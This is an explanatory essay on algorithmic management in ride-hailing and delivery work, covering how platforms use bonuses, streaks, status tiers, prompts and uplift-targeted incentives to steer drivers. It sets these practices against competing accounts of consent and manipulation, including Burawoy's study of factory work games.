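# When algorithmic management wins workers' consent and when it manipulates them

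## The basic ideas of algorithmic management, consent and manipulation

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft manage their drivers through a phone app. The app shows the driver one trip at a time, along with bonuses, ratings and maps of where demand is high. A driver may decline any trip and may log off between trips. Suppose a driver plans to stop at eight in the evening but is still working at ten. Nobody ordered her to stay, but shortly before eight the app offered her a bonus for a few more trips. She tried to earn it and kept accepting trips. If a friend asked, she would probably say she had decided to carry on.

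Whether this was her own decision, in a sense that others ought to respect, depends on what such a decision requires. It may be enough that she could have gone home. It may also matter whether she knew what the extra trips would earn her after fuel, whether she could afford to stop, and how the company came to show her that bonus at that moment. Researchers disagree about which of these things count, partly because they use the same words in different senses.

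### What algorithmic management is

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do what managers do: assign work, set pay, monitor, evaluate, reward and dismiss. The software need not include AI; a rota program that follows fixed rules qualifies. Lee and three colleagues introduced the concept in 2015 to describe how Uber and Lyft run a workforce that they do not formally employ. The essay *Algorithmic Management*, which traces this history, credits the concept with correcting the platforms' claim to be technology companies whose neutral infrastructure let two sets of entrepreneurs find each other. Researchers who looked at what the software did found that it acted much more like a boss. The Wharton professor Lindsey Cameron, who has studied ride-hail drivers, said in an interview for the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight* that in a typical shift a driver might complete a dozen rides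 but have more than a hundred separate interactions with the algorithm.

The software varies considerably in how much it leaves to human managers. Wood, in a 2021 review that the essay draws on, calls a system "conditional" if human managers are expected to step in when the software prompts them, "high" if it runs without anyone needing to step in, and "full" if nobody can. Most known cases are conditional. In warehouses, for example, managers encourage or discipline workers when the software prompts them to. Ride-hailing is one of the rare examples of the "high" kind, so the driver who stayed out until ten is not a typical worker under algorithmic management. She is still a useful case because no supervisor stands between her and the software, and almost all of the company's influence on her comes through her screen and her pay.

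### How common it is

The highest figures come from a survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), by Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, reports on the survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The managers were asked about fifteen tools for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers, from software that allocates shifts to software that tracks location or keeps a leaderboard. According to the OECD's summary, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90% of the American firms had adopted at least one of these tools, against an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. More than three-quarters of the American managers said their firms had ten or more. Across all the countries, tools that reward good performance were more common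 (23%) than tools that sanction poor performance (14%).

These rates are high partly because of how adoption is counted. A firm counts as an adopter if it uses even one tool, including a program that only collects data on workers. The OECD itself attributes the high rates to this broad definition. The percentages are also shares of firms, so a firm that uses a program to plan one department's shifts counts as much as one in which software runs everything.

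Surveys of workers give lower numbers. Around a third of working adults in the United States report automated management of their tasks and schedules, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2024). The newest source for the European Union is *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) by Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions. In the 2024 Eurofound survey it draws on, 19% of responding employees said that software tracked how well they worked, 18% that it gave them their tasks, and 10% that it determined their hours. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives 21% for tasks and 24% for schedules. The two surveys' figures are fairly close for tasks but differ widely for hours, perhaps because "determining" someone's hours sounds like more control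 than drawing up the roster.

Other totals are harder to use. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), reports that algorithmic management affects 42.3% of EU workers, citing the same 2024 survey that Eurofound used. Eurofound's three shares cover at most 47% of workers, assuming no overlap, so 42.3% implies either very little overlap or a wider definition. EPRS also lists figures of 51.3% from Eurobarometer, the EU's opinion poll, and 14.5% from a survey of firms. It advises caution with all three because the surveys differ in their questions and respondents. A newer Eurobarometer, which The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reported in October, found that 42% of small and medium-sized firms and "mid-caps", the next size up, use AI or algorithmic management. That figure combines the two, however, and the firms described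 only 2% of decisions as fully automated.

The worker surveys are the better guide to how many people are in a position like the driver's. About a fifth of employees in the EU, and perhaps a third of working adults in the United States, get tasks or schedules from a program, most of them in ordinary jobs. Within the EU, Eurofound found the practice most common in finance and real estate, information and communications, and transport. Few of these people are managed as closely as platform workers. In another survey, which Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* describes, three-quarters of the online platform workers surveyed reported constant time tracking. The Joint Research Centre classifies only 2% of all EU workers as being under strong forms of both digital monitoring and algorithmic management.

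### What a wage buys

Hiring someone for eight hours is less predictable than ordering a tonne of steel, because the employer does not know how much work will get done. Sociologists call this problem the indeterminacy of labour, and managers faced it long before they had software. Smith's *Rediscovery of the Labour Process* locates it in the contract, where the two sides normally agree the wage in advance but leave the work itself open, and the employer fills in the rest within common norms of fairness. The worker has sold a capacity to work, which Marx called labour power, and how it is used depends partly on the worker's habits, loyalties and opinions about what a fair day's work is. The labour process is the activity that turns this capacity into work done, and labour process theory is the branch of sociology that studies it.

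Harry Braverman, whose *Labor and Monopoly Capital* shaped this field in the 1970s, wrote that the capacity to work that an employer buys is "infinite in potential" but limited in practice by the workers' state of mind, their history and the conditions of the job. Minotakis (2026) quotes this passage in *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* to explain why employers have to keep finding ways to direct and evaluate work, while workers keep pushing back.

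Broadly, an employer can force effort, pay for it or win it, and most workplaces mix all three. Forcing effort means close supervision and the threat of dismissal. It works, but Smith notes that rigid control is expensive and can be counter-productive, above all with skilled workers whose judgement the employer needs. Paying for effort means tying pay to output, as with piece rates, where a worker earns a set amount per unit. This narrows the gap between what the employer pays for and what it gets, but somebody still has to set the rate, and workers may decide they have earned enough for one day. Winning effort means getting workers to want to do the work well or fast, through pride, career prospects, trust or interest in the task.

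A ride-hail company pays its drivers by the trip, so a slow hour costs it little in wages, but it is uncertain whether drivers will work at all. Harvey (2024), in *A third indeterminacy of labour power*, notes that labour process theorists often describe labour as indeterminate in two ways: workers can hold back effort, and they can leave. An employee leaves by resigning, which most people do only a few times in their lives, while a driver can log off every evening and come back the next day. So the company cannot know how many cars will be on the road at nine on a Friday, and if drivers really are free to refuse, it cannot order anyone to be there. It has to pay more or find some other way to make them want to stay.

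### Two meanings of consent

An employer wins workers' consent when they participate actively and willingly in work on terms they did not set. Labour sociologists take this sense of the word from Michael Burawoy (1947–2025), who worked in an American factory and wrote about why his fellow workers tried so hard. Consent in this sense is a fact about behaviour, so an observer can establish it by watching how people work and listening to how they talk about it, without deciding whether the terms are fair. Cameron uses the word in much the same way when she asks how one gets people to "enthusiastically comply with rules".

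Consent has a different role in ethics and in much of medicine and law. A patient's consent, for example, makes permissible an operation that would otherwise be an assault. Agreement usually counts as valid consent only if it is informed, voluntary and competent. The person must know what they are agreeing to, be free enough to refuse, and be capable of making the decision. How much each condition demands is disputed. In the OECD survey, 27% of the managers whose firms use these tools reported that they could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations. If "informed" meant understanding the software, many managers would fail to meet the condition, along with their workers. Far more people could meet it if "informed" meant knowing the terms that affect their pay and access to work.

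A worker can consent in Burawoy's sense without giving valid consent. Suppose a delivery company gives "gold" status to couriers who accept 95% of the orders they see, and tells them that gold couriers get better-paid orders. One courier accepts nearly every order, rides fast, enjoys keeping his status and passes on tips to newcomers. He consents in Burawoy's sense. But the company has lied to him, because status has no effect on who gets which order. He accepts badly paid deliveries for a benefit that does not exist, so his agreement to them is not informed, however enthusiastic he is.

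Workers can also give valid consent but little of the other kind, willing cooperation. For example, a night guard who had other offers, and who read and understood her contract, may still grudgingly do the bare minimum for years.

The two senses are easy to confuse, even for careful researchers. Cameron calls ride-hail driving a "good bad job", meaning work that is attractive and meaningful in ways that mask structural problems. She found that most of the drivers she talked to enjoy the work, or at least prefer it to their alternatives, which is a finding about consent in Burawoy's sense. The further claim that their enjoyment masks something needs an argument about what is wrong with the job and what the drivers fail to see. Evidence that they are willing is not enough to establish it. Nor is drivers' enthusiasm enough to show that a company treats them properly.

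### Ways of influencing a worker

At five to eight the company could try to keep the driver on the road by coercion, persuasion or an incentive. Coercion gets someone to act through a threat that leaves no acceptable alternative. The company would be coercing the driver if it warned that it would close the account of anyone who logged off before ten and she had no other way of paying the rent. Persuasion influences a person by giving them reasons or information to weigh, such as an accurate notice that a concert nearby ends at half past nine. An incentive, such as twenty dollars extra for three more trips, changes the benefits or drawbacks of an option and leaves the choice to the person.

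A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any option or much changing what each option pays. If an app lines up each driver's next trip automatically, more drivers will keep working, even though they can stop by declining the trip with one tap.

Manipulation is the hardest of these words to define. Roughly, it is influence that is neither force nor honest persuasion. Almost everyone would call it manipulation if a company announced a rush of passengers that it knew to be imaginary. But the description is too broad, because it also covers paying someone an ordinary wage, which few people consider manipulative. Philosophers disagree about what the definition needs to add, and their disagreement matters most when every word on the screen is true.

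The same offer can fall under several of these headings, so calling it a bonus does little to classify it. The twenty dollars is an incentive. Showing it at five to eight, when she is about to stop, may work as a nudge. If the wording leads her to misjudge what the trips will earn her, the offer may also be manipulative.

In gamification, management builds game features into work, such as points, levels, streaks and challenges. A work game is one that workers themselves make out of their work, with their own goals and tricks. Minotakis gives the example of delivery riders who look for the best place to wait near a popular restaurant, or who try to work out what ratio of accepted to declined orders brings the best offers. Researchers have often equated gamification with the work games that Burawoy described. *Algorithmic Management* objects that his idea belongs to a larger theory about workplaces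 where jobs were secure and stable, and makes little sense outside that theory. In practice, gamification and work games can mix, since drivers may turn a bonus scheme that management designed into a game with their own rules.

Four positions differ on when willingness like the driver's deserves respect. Burawoy and those who follow him look at the game workers play and what playing it leads them to accept. Defenders of workers' choices look at the options people had and the ones they took. A third group looks at how much the worker depends on the platform, and at domination, which means being subject to another's power to change one's situation at will, whether or not anyone uses that power. A fourth looks at the influence itself and asks whether the company got the extra two hours by manipulating the driver.

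## How an app steers workers who are free to refuse

A ride-hail company that cannot order a driver to stay on the road can still change what her next trips pay and what her screen shows. It also decides what to hide from her, such as the offers it has made to other drivers.

### Bonuses for a number of trips

The simplest tool is a lump sum for completing a set number of trips, which Uber calls a Quest and Lyft calls a Ride Challenge. Uber's *Driver Promotions* gives the examples of $40 extra for 40 trips in a week and $100 extra for 30 trips over three days. The driver sees the target, the sum and the deadline. According to Uber's *How Quest works* (2022), she checks in the app whether she is eligible, picks one of several tiers before the period starts, and can follow her progress on the screen.

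Suppose a driver named Ana nets $9 a trip after fuel and other costs, and the company offers her a $60 bonus for completing 50 trips in a week. Spread over all 50 trips, the bonus adds $1.20 to each, a raise of about 13%. But if she stops at 49, she gets none of it, so her incentive to take the next trip depends on the $60 divided by the number of trips she has left. With ten trips left, the bonus adds $6 to each, and with three left, it adds $20. The 50th trip brings in the full $60 on top of the usual $9, and any trip after that nets $9 again.

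Suppose Ana has done 47 trips by Sunday evening and had planned to stop. Three more would take her about an hour and a half. Without the bonus they would bring in $27, or $18 an hour, and she might well prefer to go home. With it they bring in $87, or $58 an hour. Carrying on is sensible, and she need not be confused or weak-willed to do it. It is harder to say whether aiming for 50 made sense on Monday, when she had to weigh a week's driving against a bonus she might miss. If a flat tyre stops her at 48, the company keeps the benefit of any extra trips she made to reach 50 and pays no bonus.

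Averages can mislead drivers about these offers. The Rideshare Guy, a blog for drivers, described a Lyft driver in Minneapolis who could earn a bonus of $69 for 50 rides or $107 for 60, and calculated that this came to $1.38 or $1.78 per ride. But a driver who has already done 50 rides would get another $38 for the next ten, or $3.80 each. The blog asked readers to send in screenshots of their own offers. Drivers have to share their offers like this because the app shows each driver only their own terms. Uber says that not all promotions are available to all drivers, and lists demand, holidays, city events and star rating among the factors that may decide who gets one.

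Drivers now have more say over their targets. Uber's *Earn more with Quest* (2022) announced that drivers in Canada, who previously had to take the Quest they were given, could choose one. Uber's *Select drivers can earn extra by choosing a Quest* adds that there was no penalty for falling short, though a driver who chose nothing got a default Quest. Lyft's *New driver improvements to take your drive further* says drivers can pick the exact number of rides for a challenge, which lets them fit the bonus around their plans. The choice may also help the company, since a driver who picks 60 rides over 50 reveals how much she thinks she can manage.

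A threshold can also give drivers a reason to keep working after they pass it. Uber's *How the service fee promotion works* describes an offer that cuts the company's fee to 5% for the rest of the week once a driver completes 50 trips. A driver who gets there by Friday has a weekend of better-paid trips ahead, but getting there late on Sunday brings almost no gain. The offer therefore rewards driving a lot early in the week and then carrying on.

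### Streaks and status

A streak bonus pays drivers for completing several trips in a row. Uber says that in its Consecutive Trips promotion, the driver starts in a marked zone and completes three trips without rejecting a request or going offline. A tracker in the corner of the screen counts the trips, according to Uber's *Consecutive Trips FAQ*. Uber makes these offers where it expects more riders than drivers, and the amount depends on where the driver starts, as the company explains in *New promotion amounts by zone with Consecutive Trips*.

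The driver knows the bonus when she starts but not what the second and third trips will be. Suppose the streak pays $12, and after two trips Ana receives a request that would net her only $2. She would normally decline it, but declining now would also lose her the $12, so the trip is worth $14 to her. She is still free to refuse, but the streak makes refusing expensive, most of all on the last trip. Uber (2024) describes a milder version, in which the bonus is a percentage that rises with each trip in a row and falls by one level if the driver declines or cancels. A drop from 15% to 10%, for example, lowers her next payment by $1 on a $20 fare.

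Status tiers influence drivers over a longer period. Under Uber's original terms for Uber Pro in California, drivers collect points towards Gold, Platinum and Diamond status. They also need an average rating of at least 4.85, and they have to earn their tier again in every programme period. In February 2026 the company began launching a new version with different terms in some places (Uber, 2026). Drivers cannot take their status to another company. Vasudevan and Chan (2022) point out in *Gamification and work games* that drivers have to stay on the platform to keep what they have built up. A driver close to losing Gold therefore has a reason to work this week that is largely separate from what this week's trips pay.

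An app can also reward workers with information for accepting trips. Uber once responded to a 56% rise in pickup times in California by limiting upfront trip details to drivers who had accepted five of their last ten requests. Uber's *Upcoming changes to the driver app* presents this as a way to reduce delays while keeping the feature. But drivers who used the details to turn down too many bad trips would lose access to that information.

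### Maps, queues and countdowns

A surge map colours the areas where prices are high, but it does not show whether the price will last until the driver arrives or how many other drivers are already on their way. *Driver Positioning and Incentive Budgeting with an Escrow Mechanism for Ridesharing Platforms* (Ong, Freund and Crapis, 2021), a paper on Lyft's system, explains why experienced drivers advise against "chasing the surge". Prices at three busy spots within a mile of each other in the San Francisco Bay Area changed quickly and unpredictably. A driver might arrive to find the surge over. She might also sit idle because the high price put passengers off, and then get a request from a cheaper area nearby.

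Lyft replaced its map with Personal Power Zones. The driver saw a marked area and a fixed bonus, qualified for the bonus by entering the area, and received it after her next ride. Ong and colleagues report that the change raised bookings by 0.5% and cut driver cancellations by 13%, and that the vast majority of drivers in internal surveys preferred it to the old map. Lyft steered its drivers better by making the offer clearer, so effective steering does not always depend on withholding information. Lyft's current bonuses, Turbo and Flash Turbo, are percentages that drivers can see on the map. The company plans Turbo in advance and adds Flash Turbo in real time. According to Lyft's *Tools to take your drive further*, both are available only in some regions.

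How the app presents an opportunity can matter, as well as how much the opportunity pays. Vasudevan and Chan examined Uber's app using company material from 2016 to 2019, drivers' screenshots and tutorial videos. They describe pop-up alerts about a "high demand area", which the map may colour deep red, with the route already worked out and a large blue button reading "LET'S GO". The earnings page showed completed bonuses in green and missed ones in red, with a short message about the failure. The red marking doesn't change a driver's pay or options, so if it gets her to work more the next week, it does so through her feelings about missing the target.

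Some platforms also send a driver her next request before the current ride ends. This fills the gap between trips, when she would most naturally stop. She has to answer while she still has a passenger in the car, and declining costs her money if she is on a streak. *The Game Behind the Gig Economy* (Bachmann, 2025) compares the feature to Netflix's autoplay, which starts the next episode unless the viewer stops it.

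Requests also come with a short countdown, after which the driver loses the offer. To judge an offer properly, she has to work out its cost and duration. For example, a $12 payment for nine miles of driving, including the trip to the pickup, nets her $9.30 if her car costs 30 cents a mile to run. That is about $22 an hour if the job takes 25 minutes and $14 an hour if it takes 40. Few people can do this calculation in a few seconds while driving, so many will use a rule of thumb or just accept.

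Better information makes the countdown less of a problem. Upfront Fares shows drivers the pay and destination before they accept. Uber tried it in a few cities, then began extending it to most of the United States. Uber's *Get extra requests with Trip Radar* describes a list of nearby requests that several drivers can see at once, in addition to the "Exclusive" ones that go to a single driver. The list gives each driver more to choose from, but she may lose a job to another driver while she is still thinking about it.

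### Choosing who gets which offer

A bonus costs the company money even if it changes nothing. What the company wants to know is the uplift, meaning the extra work an incentive causes, compared with what the same worker would have done without it. Software can estimate this from past offers and experiments, and then choose an offer *a* for each driver *i* so as to make the following sum as large as possible within a budget:

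Sum over all drivers of: v × (E[trips of *i* with *a*] − E[trips of *i* without *a*]) − E[cost of *a* for *i*]

Here v is what one extra trip is worth to the company before it pays any bonus, and E is the expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. The company can always make no offer, which has a value of zero.

Suppose v is $15 and the offer is again $60 for 50 trips. Ben would make 50 trips this week anyway, so offering him the bonus costs the company $60 and adds no trips. Ana would make 45 without the offer. With it, she has a 70% chance of reaching 50 and otherwise adds no trips. Her expected uplift is 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 trips, worth $52.50. The expected cost is 0.7 × $60 = $42, so offering Ana the bonus gives the company an expected gain of $10.50.

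If the company makes the offer only to Ana and she reaches the target, both drivers end the week with 50 trips, but Ana earns $510 and Ben $450. Ben gets less for the same work because the company could already count on him, so targeting by uplift can favour the less committed driver.

The company would do better to offer Ben the same $60 for 55 trips than to leave him out. If he too has a 70% chance of reaching 55, and adds nothing if he falls short, the company gains $10.50 from him on average as well.

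| What the company offers | From Ana | From Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 for 50 trips, to both | +$10.50 | −$60.00 | −$49.50 |
| $60 for 50 trips, to Ana only | +$10.50 | $0 | +$10.50 |
| $60 for 50 trips to Ana, for 55 trips to Ben | +$10.50 | +$10.50 | +$21.00 |

In this simplified example, the company's expected gain from a driver is her chance of reaching the target multiplied by (v × extra trips − bonus). With these figures, the company profits from her success only if the target is more than four trips above what she would do anyway. If the target is much higher than that, she will probably not reach it and may not try. The most profitable target is therefore a little above her usual weekly number of trips, which the company needs to know to set it.

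*A General Framework for Budgeted Threshold Incentives on Request* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sets targets in this way for couriers at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. The system groups couriers by their recent activity and bases each group's targets on how many deliveries its members usually complete. It maximises uplift while keeping spending within a band around the budget, whereas the formula above subtracts the cost directly. In the paper's words, a target that a courier would reach anyway "pays for no extra work", and the aim is to place it "so that a little extra effort, freely chosen, earns a clearly stated reward".

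A company can benefit from this without singling anyone out. In one of the paper's simulations, sorting workers into five groups by their history and planning for each group gave 94.6% of the value of planning for each person separately. Wu and colleagues used the records of 3,000 couriers to test the system's forecasts of who would reach which target. They simulated how couriers would respond to the offers, so the paper shows how such a system chooses targets but does not measure how much more real couriers work because of it.

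Some evidence also suggests that active workers have received smaller incentives. *MMCE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a paper on food delivery by researchers at Alibaba, reports that an earlier way of allocating incentives gave small amounts to highly active couriers and larger amounts to less active ones. It also assumes, from business knowledge, that able couriers complete more orders without an incentive and add fewer with one. The evidence from the United States is more anecdotal. Bachmann repeats an account by Sarah Mason, who drove for Lyft, of bonuses above $100 for drivers who had not logged on for a while. Targeting by uplift would produce this pattern, but one driver's account cannot show how the company chose whom to pay. Uber's public list of factors does not include a driver's past number of trips, but the company says the list is incomplete.

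The formula also leaves out how drivers may respond once they notice the pattern. If Ben suspects that working hard gets him worse offers, he may take a few quiet weeks to attract a better one, and the company then loses trips it used to get without a bonus. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and it gives companies a reason not to offer steady workers too little. Unlike uplift targeting, status tiers reward the drivers who already do the most.

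### What the companies have measured

Companies differ in how finely they target. *Practical Marketplace Optimization at Uber Using Causally-Informed Machine Learning* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that divides Uber's weekly incentive budget between cities and types of programme, which staff used to do in spreadsheets. The system uses experiments on individual users to estimate how drivers and riders respond, but it sets budgets for whole cities. In tests on past data, an extra dollar of budget did 9.23% more for Uber's goal than under a baseline model in the United States, and 2.59% more in Brazil. Uber did not disclose exactly what that goal was.

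DiDi, the Chinese ride-hailing company, has published work on both individual and city-wide incentives. *Environment Reconstruction with Hidden Confounders for Reinforcement Learning based Recommendation* (2019) describes software that chose a bonus programme for each driver every day. The researchers simulated drivers using past data, then used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score, to find a policy that worked well in the simulation. Nobody at the company has to think of the tactic that this method finds. They then randomly split the drivers in three cities into two equal groups. Drivers under the new policy completed 11.74% more orders than drivers under the existing one, and their total income was 8.71% higher. Their income per order was therefore about 2.7% lower, perhaps because the additional trips were shorter or the bonuses smaller.

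DiDi's newer system avoids targeting individual drivers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *D³-Subsidy* that overly personalised incentives can raise concerns about fairness among drivers who face similar conditions. Their software adjusts one setting for the whole city every few minutes, then bases each order's subsidy on the order's value, up to a cap, without using the driver's identity.

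In a week-long test in one city in February 2026, DiDi applied the new system to half of all orders and its existing one to the rest. The new system raised completed rides by 1.59% and drivers' revenue by 2.31%, so revenue per ride went up slightly. But drivers could choose between orders from both halves, so some of the gain may have come from drivers switching to the better-paid orders. The gains were smaller than in the 2019 test, but the two tests used different baselines, so the difference doesn't measure how much DiDi gives up by treating drivers alike.

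At Alibaba, Chen and colleagues ran a randomised test with equal budgets and found that their system raised the return on incentive spending by 12%. All these figures come from the companies' own researchers, and they measure improvements over an earlier system, not the total effect of using incentives. They are good evidence that software can get more work out of the same budget. They are much weaker evidence on whether drivers are better off, because none of the headline results measures drivers' hourly earnings after costs, which outside pay audits try to establish.

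### The experiments that Scheiber reported

The best-known account of these methods, Noam Scheiber's "How Uber Uses Psychological Tricks to Push Its Drivers' Buttons," appeared in the *New York Times* in April 2017, before most of this research. Scheiber reported that Uber employed hundreds of social and data scientists and borrowed techniques from video games to keep its drivers on the road. When one driver tried to log off, the app told him that he was $10 away from $330 in net earnings and asked whether he was sure he wanted to go offline. The button to keep driving was already highlighted. Other drivers saw similar messages for months, often with sums that seemed arbitrary.

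Scheiber also reported that some male local managers at Uber had texted drivers under a woman's name because drivers responded better to it. To encourage new drivers to complete the 25 rides they needed for a signing bonus, Uber congratulated them when they were almost halfway. Consultants at Lyft tested whether drivers were more likely to switch from quiet hours to busy ones when shown how much they could gain by switching or how much they were losing by staying put. The message about losses worked better, but Lyft decided not to use it. Within days, the law and economics scholar Manne (2017) published a critical reply, *How Uber uses innovative management tactics to incentivize its drivers*, whose title presents Scheiber's "tricks" as ordinary management.

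Later sources confirm part of this picture. Uber's website describes trip targets, progress trackers and streaks, and Vasudevan and Chan document the alerts and colours of the redesigned app. Giles, on Uber's website, describes Quests in which the goal is an earnings total, though the driver chooses the goal in advance and gets paid for reaching it. Upfront Fares have reduced one problem with the 2017 app, which showed drivers much less about a trip before they accepted it.

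The evidence for the log-off message is weaker. Vasudevan and Chan rely on Scheiber for it and date it to the app that Uber replaced in 2018, so it is safest to treat it as a practice of that period. The idea behind it persists in later research. *Frailty-Aware Transformer for Recurrent Survival Modeling of Driver Retention in Ride-Hailing Platforms* (2025) models when drivers end their shifts. It reviews research suggesting that drivers work towards an expected level of earnings, and that clear goals and feedback make them less likely to sign off early. A company that could predict when a driver was about to stop would know when a message was most likely to keep her driving.

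### Three offers to one driver

Three simplified cases make it easier to compare views about when such influence is acceptable. In each, Ana nets $9 a trip and would make 45 trips this week if the company did nothing. Everything on her screen is true, and she can ignore it without penalty.

The first is the open offer. On Monday morning the company offers every driver in the city $60 for completing 50 trips by the end of Sunday. It publishes the same terms for everyone, including which trips count. Ana and Ben both see a target of 50, although Ben would reach it without the bonus.

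In the personalised offer, the bonus is still $60 and the deadline is the same, but software sets each driver's target from that driver's own history. Ana's target is 50 and Ben's is 55. The app does not show how the company set these targets or that other drivers have different ones. Ana's screen looks the same as it does under the open offer, and she would earn the same amount by reaching 50. The two offers differ in why her target is 50, what she could find out about it, and how the company treats Ben.

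On Thursday evening, Ana has made nine trips and earned $81. When she taps the button to go offline, the app shows a log-off prompt saying that she is only $9 away from $90 and asking whether she wants to keep driving. The button to continue is brighter than the one to stop, but both work with a single tap. The app sets the target at $90 because that is close to what she has already earned. She gets no bonus for reaching it, so a tenth trip would pay the same $9 without the prompt.

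## Burawoy's theory that work games produce consent

In 1974 and 1975 Michael Burawoy spent ten months operating machines in an engine factory in South Chicago. The other operators worked hard to reach output targets that nobody had ordered them to reach, and some were in a foul mood if they fell short, although their basic pay was safe. In *Manufacturing Consent* (1979), Burawoy argued that they had made a game out of the work and that playing it led them to accept terms they had no part in setting. If he was right, people can work hard for a company without orders, threats or much loyalty, which is roughly what a ride-hail company needs from its drivers.

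### Two studies of one factory

Industrial sociologists had been asking since the 1930s why workers did not work harder. Donald Roy, who worked in the same factory about thirty years before Burawoy, found that operators routinely held back output. They stopped at a quota on well-paid jobs so that management would not notice how easy the jobs were, and they slowed down on badly paid ones because no realistic effort would earn them a bonus. Burawoy asked instead why operators worked as hard as they did when they had so many reasons to hold back.

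Burawoy and Lukacs (1985) admit in *Mythologies of Work* that Burawoy worked at the factory because it was the only place he could get a job, not because he had picked it for the comparison. A close relation who managed its engineering department helped him get hired. The factory, which they call Allied, employed about a thousand people and belonged to Allis-Chalmers, a maker of farm and construction machinery.

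Management had changed how it policed the work since Roy's day. In the 1940s time-study men walked the shop floor with stopwatches, timing any job whose rate they thought too generous. The operators deceived them easily, and the foremen disliked them as much as the operators did. By the 1970s industrial engineers in a distant office were reading output records instead, and they had little idea which rates were too generous. Operators therefore had fewer open fights with management over rates and more room to manage their own output.

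### Making out

Each operator ran one machine, such as a lathe or a drill. For every job, the engineers set the number of pieces that counted as 100%. The company guaranteed pay at the 100% level, so an operator who produced only 70% still got full basic pay. Above 100%, pay rose with output. The operators called earning this extra pay "making out", and each had a personal target that depended on the job, the machine and experience. Some were happy with 125%, while others wanted 140%, which everyone treated as the ceiling.

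Suppose the standard is 80 pieces a shift and the basic pay is $40. An operator earns $40 whether they make 56 pieces or 80. Each further piece adds 50 cents, so 112 pieces, or 140% of the standard, earn $56. An operator therefore loses no pay by working slowly on a job where even 80 is hard to reach, but on an easier job they earn more with each piece from 81 to 112.

One day the work goes well and an operator makes 120 pieces, or 150% of the standard. Handing in all of them would earn him $60, which is $4 more than he gets for 112. But Allied's engineers left a rate alone only as long as nobody handed in more than 140%. If they saw 150% and raised the standard to 100 pieces, 112 pieces would earn $44.80 instead of $56, a loss of $11.20 a shift for him and everyone else who did that job. So he hands in 112 pieces and keeps eight back in what operators called a "kitty". If a tool breaks the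 next day and he makes only 104, he adds the eight and hands in 112 again.

The ceiling was thus a defence against the ratchet effect. It worked only if everyone respected it, and Minotakis notes that operators disciplined colleagues who exceeded it.

Operators also needed help to reach 140%. Before starting a job, an operator needed tools from the crib, raw pieces from a truck driver, and an inspector's approval of the first piece. Queues formed at the crib and the inspector's office at the beginning of a shift. Later, an urgent order might force the operator to take apart a machine he had just set up. The auxiliary workers earned a fixed daily rate, so they gained nothing by hurrying, but foremen often helped operators make out. A good player knew which jobs to hope for, whom to stay friendly with, and when he could no longer reach 140% that shift.

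### From the game to consent

Burawoy's argument begins with the idea that people playing a game take its rules for granted. Someone trying to win at chess does not stop to ask why bishops move diagonally. Likewise, an operator who has made 98 pieces with an hour left thinks about the next 14 and takes the standard, the pay system and the company's ownership of the engines as given. Burawoy wrote that "the play of the game itself" brought managers' and workers' interests together more than the money did. Both wanted the operator to make out and the game to continue.

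The best evidence that work games produce consent comes from Burawoy's own experience. He arrived as a Marxist who knew the theory of exploitation well, and he was soon as absorbed in making out as everyone else. The game also made long, repetitive shifts pass faster and gave people something to be good at. But making out could raise a day's pay by 40%, and Burawoy could not tell from ten months of working alongside people how hard they would have tried for the game alone.

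Burawoy's later research makes it harder to infer consent from effort. In 1984 he spent two months as a drill operator at Banki, a Hungarian factory with similar machines and individual piece rates but no guaranteed minimum, so an operator who produced 50% got 50% of the pay. Burawoy and Lukacs found that people at Banki worked at least as intensively as people at Allied, which they attributed partly to the constant pressure to make the rates. Fear for one's wages can evidently produce as much effort as a game does. Allied was puzzling because operators there worked hard even though their basic pay was guaranteed.

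Burawoy also argues that the game redirected conflict with management into conflict between workers. An operator who missed 140% because the truck driver was late blamed the driver, although management had decided how many drivers to employ. Burawoy often saw such disputes, but the Hungarian comparison suggests that the game was only part of the cause. Banki's operators also chased piece rates, yet they had no such quarrels with auxiliary workers, because the factory employed enough of them. Management at Allied saved money on auxiliary staff, and the resulting shortages led to quarrels.

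Workers at Banki could also argue about the rules of the game. Management tightened some rates every year, and engineers sent their proposals to department heads, who consulted foremen, union officials and operators. In 1984 the factory adopted 294 of 385 proposed cuts. Operators with little power, including women and Roma workers, tended to end up with tougher rates. So a piece-rate game need not stop workers from disputing a particular rate, though they may not challenge the system of rates itself.

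Lastly, Burawoy argued that players lose sight of where profit comes from. In Marx's theory, profit comes from surplus value, the value that workers create beyond what their wages cost. A serf who spent three days a week on the lord's land could see which part of the work was for the lord, but a machine operator cannot, because each piece contributes to both wages and profit. Suppose each piece brings the company 80 cents after materials and other costs, and the company pays the operator 50 cents of that. The 32 pieces above the standard then earn him $16 and the company $9.60. He keeps track of his $16 all day, but nothing in the game directs his attention to the company's $9.60.

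This claim has the least support. An ethnographer can report that workers rarely talk about profit on the job, but their silence has several possible explanations. They may not see that the company gains from their extra effort, or they may know this and think the bargain fair. Calling the gain exploitation also requires accepting Marx's account of where profit comes from, which most economists reject.

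### Whether the workers are deceived

Nobody at Allied lied to the operators about the game, although Burawoy's theory can sound as if they were tricked. The operators knew the standard, the rate and the ceiling, and they themselves misled management by keeping kitties of finished pieces to report later.

Burawoy took his idea of ideology from the French Marxist Louis Althusser, who held that ideology consists more of lived experience than of ideas that someone puts into people's heads. In an interview with Varela (2019), also titled *Manufacturing Consent*, Burawoy said that under capitalism this experience "mystifies the existence of exploitation". On this view, a worker can be right about every detail of a shift and still not understand how the whole arrangement works.

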